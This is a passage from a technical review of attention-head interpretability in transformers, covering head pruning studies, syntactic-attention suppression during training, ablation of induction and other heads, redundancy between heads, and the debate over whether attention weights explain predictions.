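$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

This resembles Clark et al.'s gradient test, applied to a whole head instead of one attention weight. Taking the absolute value stops helpful and harmful effects on different inputs from cancelling out.

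Nearly any one of BERT's 144 heads can be removed on MNLI without a noticeable loss, but there is a limit to how many can be removed together. Starting with the lowest-ranked heads, Michel and colleagues could remove about 40% of them (about 58 heads) before performance dropped sharply. In the translation model, the limit was about 20%. On other tasks, BERT could lose up to 50% of its heads (CoLA and MRPC) or 60% (SST-2).

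The differences between heads develop during training. In a smaller translation model, heads mattered about equally during the first two passes through the data. From the tenth pass on, the researchers could remove up to 40% of them and keep 85% to 90% of the model's score.

Theoretical work suggests why models may have spare heads. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a task needs roughly one head for each hidden feature it depends on, so with 12 heads and four features, about eight heads could be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a model's keys among several heads reduces interference between the relations it stores, but that heads with very small keys can't represent those relations well.

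### Which heads survive

Voita and colleagues looked for three roles among the encoder heads of their translation models. A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head finds subjects, objects or modifiers at least 10% more accurately than always choosing the word at the best fixed offset. The third role, attending to rare words, belongs to a single head in the first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest word in a sentence 66% of the time, excluding sentences made up only of very common words.

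The English-to-Russian encoder started with 48 heads. It stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with only 10 heads on a standard translation dataset, and lost 0.25 BLEU with only four on subtitles. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered all the roles. Voita and colleagues concluded that heads with these roles matter most for translation and are removed last.

This encoder could lose a much larger share of its heads than Michel et al.'s models could, probably in part because it kept training. Training with few heads from the start worked less well than pruning. In one comparison, the full model scored 29.6, a model pruned in both encoder and decoder scored 29.36, and a model trained from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned one scored 28.95. Extra heads therefore seem to help a model learn, even if they can be removed later.

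Prasanna and colleagues found a less clear result for BERT. The correlation between a head surviving all five fine-tuning runs and having a heterogeneous attention pattern was 0.015, and it rose only to 0.025 when they corrected the attention weights for vector length.

Different runs also kept different heads. Agreement between the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 depending on the task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences between runs could decide which ones stayed. When the researchers fine-tuned networks made mostly of the discarded parts, starting from BERT's pre-trained weights, the average GLUE score was still 0.67, compared with 0.42 for always giving the most common answer.

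The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Positional heads have diagonal matrices, so those that survive don't count as heterogeneous, and Prasanna and colleagues found many diagonal heads among the survivors. A syntactic head that mostly attends to [SEP] may also be classified as vertical. Survival could therefore depend on a head's role without correlating with a heterogeneous pattern.

The studies also differ in task and method. A translation has to account for nearly every word of the source and its grammatical role, while a GLUE task needs one label or score per input, which a model can sometimes get right just from the words two sentences share. Voita et al.'s encoder lost about half a percent of its score. Prasanna and colleagues accepted a loss of 10%, enough for a model to lose much of what grammar contributes to its score.

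Voita and colleagues also found that as pruning continues, some roles survive by "drifting" to other heads. For example, positional heads begin to track grammatical links. Prasanna and colleagues tested whether the same heads survive every run, and did not retrain the model between removals. Their correlation would not reveal a role that is necessary in every run but filled by a different head each time.

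### Suppressing grammatical attention during training

All these tests start from a trained model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues intervened earlier, to find out whether BERT needs syntactic attention in order to learn grammar. They trained BERT-base from scratch with an extra term in the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{masked words}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

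Here $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $x_i$ according to an automatic parser, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two linked words. A positive λ discourages attention between them and a negative λ encourages it. The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. Guessing scores 0.50. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps.

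| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training lowered the BLiMP score from 0.74 to 0.67. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because encouraging syntactic attention raised the loss more but left the BLiMP score unchanged. This result is better evidence that syntactic attention matters than a high score against a treebank, which could be a side effect of training.

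However, grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues noted that suppression pushes the model to treat a text more like a bag of words. Penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help to separate the effect of grammar from that of proximity. The suppressed model still scored well above chance, so it must have learned some grammar in another way.

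More syntactic attention doesn't always make a model better. Briefly suppressing it with a training penalty did no harm and slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. Longer suppression prevented the usual sharp rise in syntactic attention, even after the researchers removed the penalty. They inferred that syntactic heads compete with another useful strategy early in training. The amount of syntactic attention also did not correlate with the model's abilities across ordinary runs that started from different random weights.

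### Removing heads chosen by their attention

Recent removal tests use newer decoders and compare removing chosen heads with removing random ones. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested induction heads on random tokens containing a sequence such as "A B … A", where the correct next token is "B". Xu selected every head that gave the first "B" at least 50 times as much attention as an average token, then set their outputs to zero. As a control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

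| Model | Heads removed | Intact accuracy (%) | Without induction heads (%) | Without random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Removing three or four heads nearly eliminated correct answers in all three models. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B also reduced its accuracy to zero, because induction heads rely on information from previous-token heads. A head can therefore be essential to a task even when its attention matrix is a plain diagonal that doesn't reveal its role in that task.

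The low starting scores make the size of the effect hard to judge. In a related test on Pythia 1B with a larger set of heads, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while removing eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%. The intact model was evidently capable of more than its 4% score, and one random control isn't enough. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads also reduced accuracy on ordinary web text, by 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

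Attention that resembles human behaviour is a poorer guide. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues studied 17 decoders with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (September 2026). The models had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers had recorded the brain activity and eye movements of people solving the same puzzles.

Researchers found two main attention profiles among the heads of Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs best matched the brain recordings. "Novelty" heads attend to the symbol that occurs only once, and "repetition" heads attend to repeated symbols. The researchers ranked the heads in every model by their similarity to each profile and zeroed them in that order. They also tested function-vector heads, which they selected because copying such a head's output from an intact prompt into a scrambled one makes the correct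 answer more likely.

| Ranking used to remove heads | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal (points) | Heads removed at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector score | 42.6 | 12.5 |
| Match with brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5 |
| Repetition profile | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Novelty profile | at most 0.3 | – |

Removing novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random heads. Removing the 800 heads most similar to the novelty profile lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. A random selection probably includes some of the few heads that matter most, which are mostly missing from the novelty selection.

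Yet in all 17 models, novelty heads attended to the symbols people looked at longest. Function-vector heads often attended to the same unique symbol, and removing these heads did great damage. A head's attention pattern therefore doesn't show whether the model depends on that head. It is unclear from the puzzles what attracts the novelty heads, because in five of the eight patterns the unique symbol is also the answer.

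Attention patterns can be a better guide when researchers first link them to a model's results, as Katzy and colleagues did with StarCoder2.

### When other heads compensate

If two heads both carry information about a verb's subject to the verb, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Tests that remove one head at a time will then make both look useless. Xu measured a clear case of this overlap in a 51-million-parameter decoder trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Four heads in its first layer attend to the place where the code word first appeared.

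| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in the layer | 0.847 |

The four separate losses add up to 0.37, but removing all four heads together costs 0.69. Judged alone, head 3 would seem almost irrelevant.

Heads can also change what they do when others are disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes "backup name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers switch off the main name movers. The number of heads a model needs also depends on its feed-forward networks, which can compensate for missing heads. When Prasanna and colleagues removed only heads from BERT, about 22% of the heads had to stay, but when they removed feed-forward networks too, 49% did.

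Removing heads in groups exposes this kind of overlap, but it can also make the heads seem more important than they are. Removal alters the vectors passed to later layers, which never received such vectors in training. Those layers may therefore fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because they need the missing information. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues compare some structures in a network to the human tailbone. A structure may form early and lose its purpose, yet become so entangled with the rest of the model that removing it does harm.

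Removing random heads from the same layers is a partial check, because it disturbs the model in a similar way. Pinier and colleagues matched their random sets by size but not by layer, and noted that small effects may reflect overlap with other heads. Timkey and Linzen redirected GPT-2's subject heads, which was gentler because each head still passed on information about a real word. However, other heads could still supply the true subject, so this doesn't rule out compensation.

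### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers have also changed attention weights to test the common practice of highlighting the most-attended words as the reason for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, based on experiments that did not include BERT. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results with a single attention layer.

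Researchers reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that doesn't mix words before attention. The mixing probably explains much of the gap, because the vector for "waste" may also carry information from the rest of the review. Abnar and Zuidema's methods are meant to correct for the same problem in transformers.

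Jain and Wallace also expected that different weights should lead to different predictions. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and often saw little change. They then searched for weights α′ as different as possible from the original weights α that kept the prediction *ŷ* almost the same. For a single alternative, the problem is

$$\max_{\alpha'} \mathrm{JS}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|\hat{y}_c(\alpha') - \hat{y}_c(\alpha)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

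where *c* runs over the possible answers and ε is 0.01 for text classification. The search often found weights close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network gave the same score with both. Showing a reader either set as the reason for the verdict would be misleading.

In some cases, such as medical notes for patients with diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words identify the disease. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their alternative weights might be ones the network would rarely produce, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations.

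Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They proposed four checks:

- comparing the model with one whose attention weights are all equal
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs
- testing frozen attention weights in a diagnostic model
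- training a complete model to attend differently, instead of altering the weights of a finished one

Reliable alternatives to the learned attention weights were sometimes found, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic test. The learned weights therefore seem to carry useful information that the alternatives lack, even when both lead to the same answer. This weakens the case against using attention as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the learned weights are the reason for a prediction.

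The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) said researchers were unlikely to settle the dispute soon, and warned that changing weights without retraining can bias a test. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urged great caution but said the weights can help diagnose a faulty model when they show attention to the wrong part of an input.

Clark and colleagues responded to the dispute by saying that they studied what a model has learned, not why it made a particular prediction. This is a good defence of their main results. For example, direct objects still attend to their verbs in head 8-10 even if another set of attention weights would give the same prediction. It is a weaker defence of using attention to explain a decision, such as using the final [CLS] row to find the words behind a fine-tuned BERT's answer.
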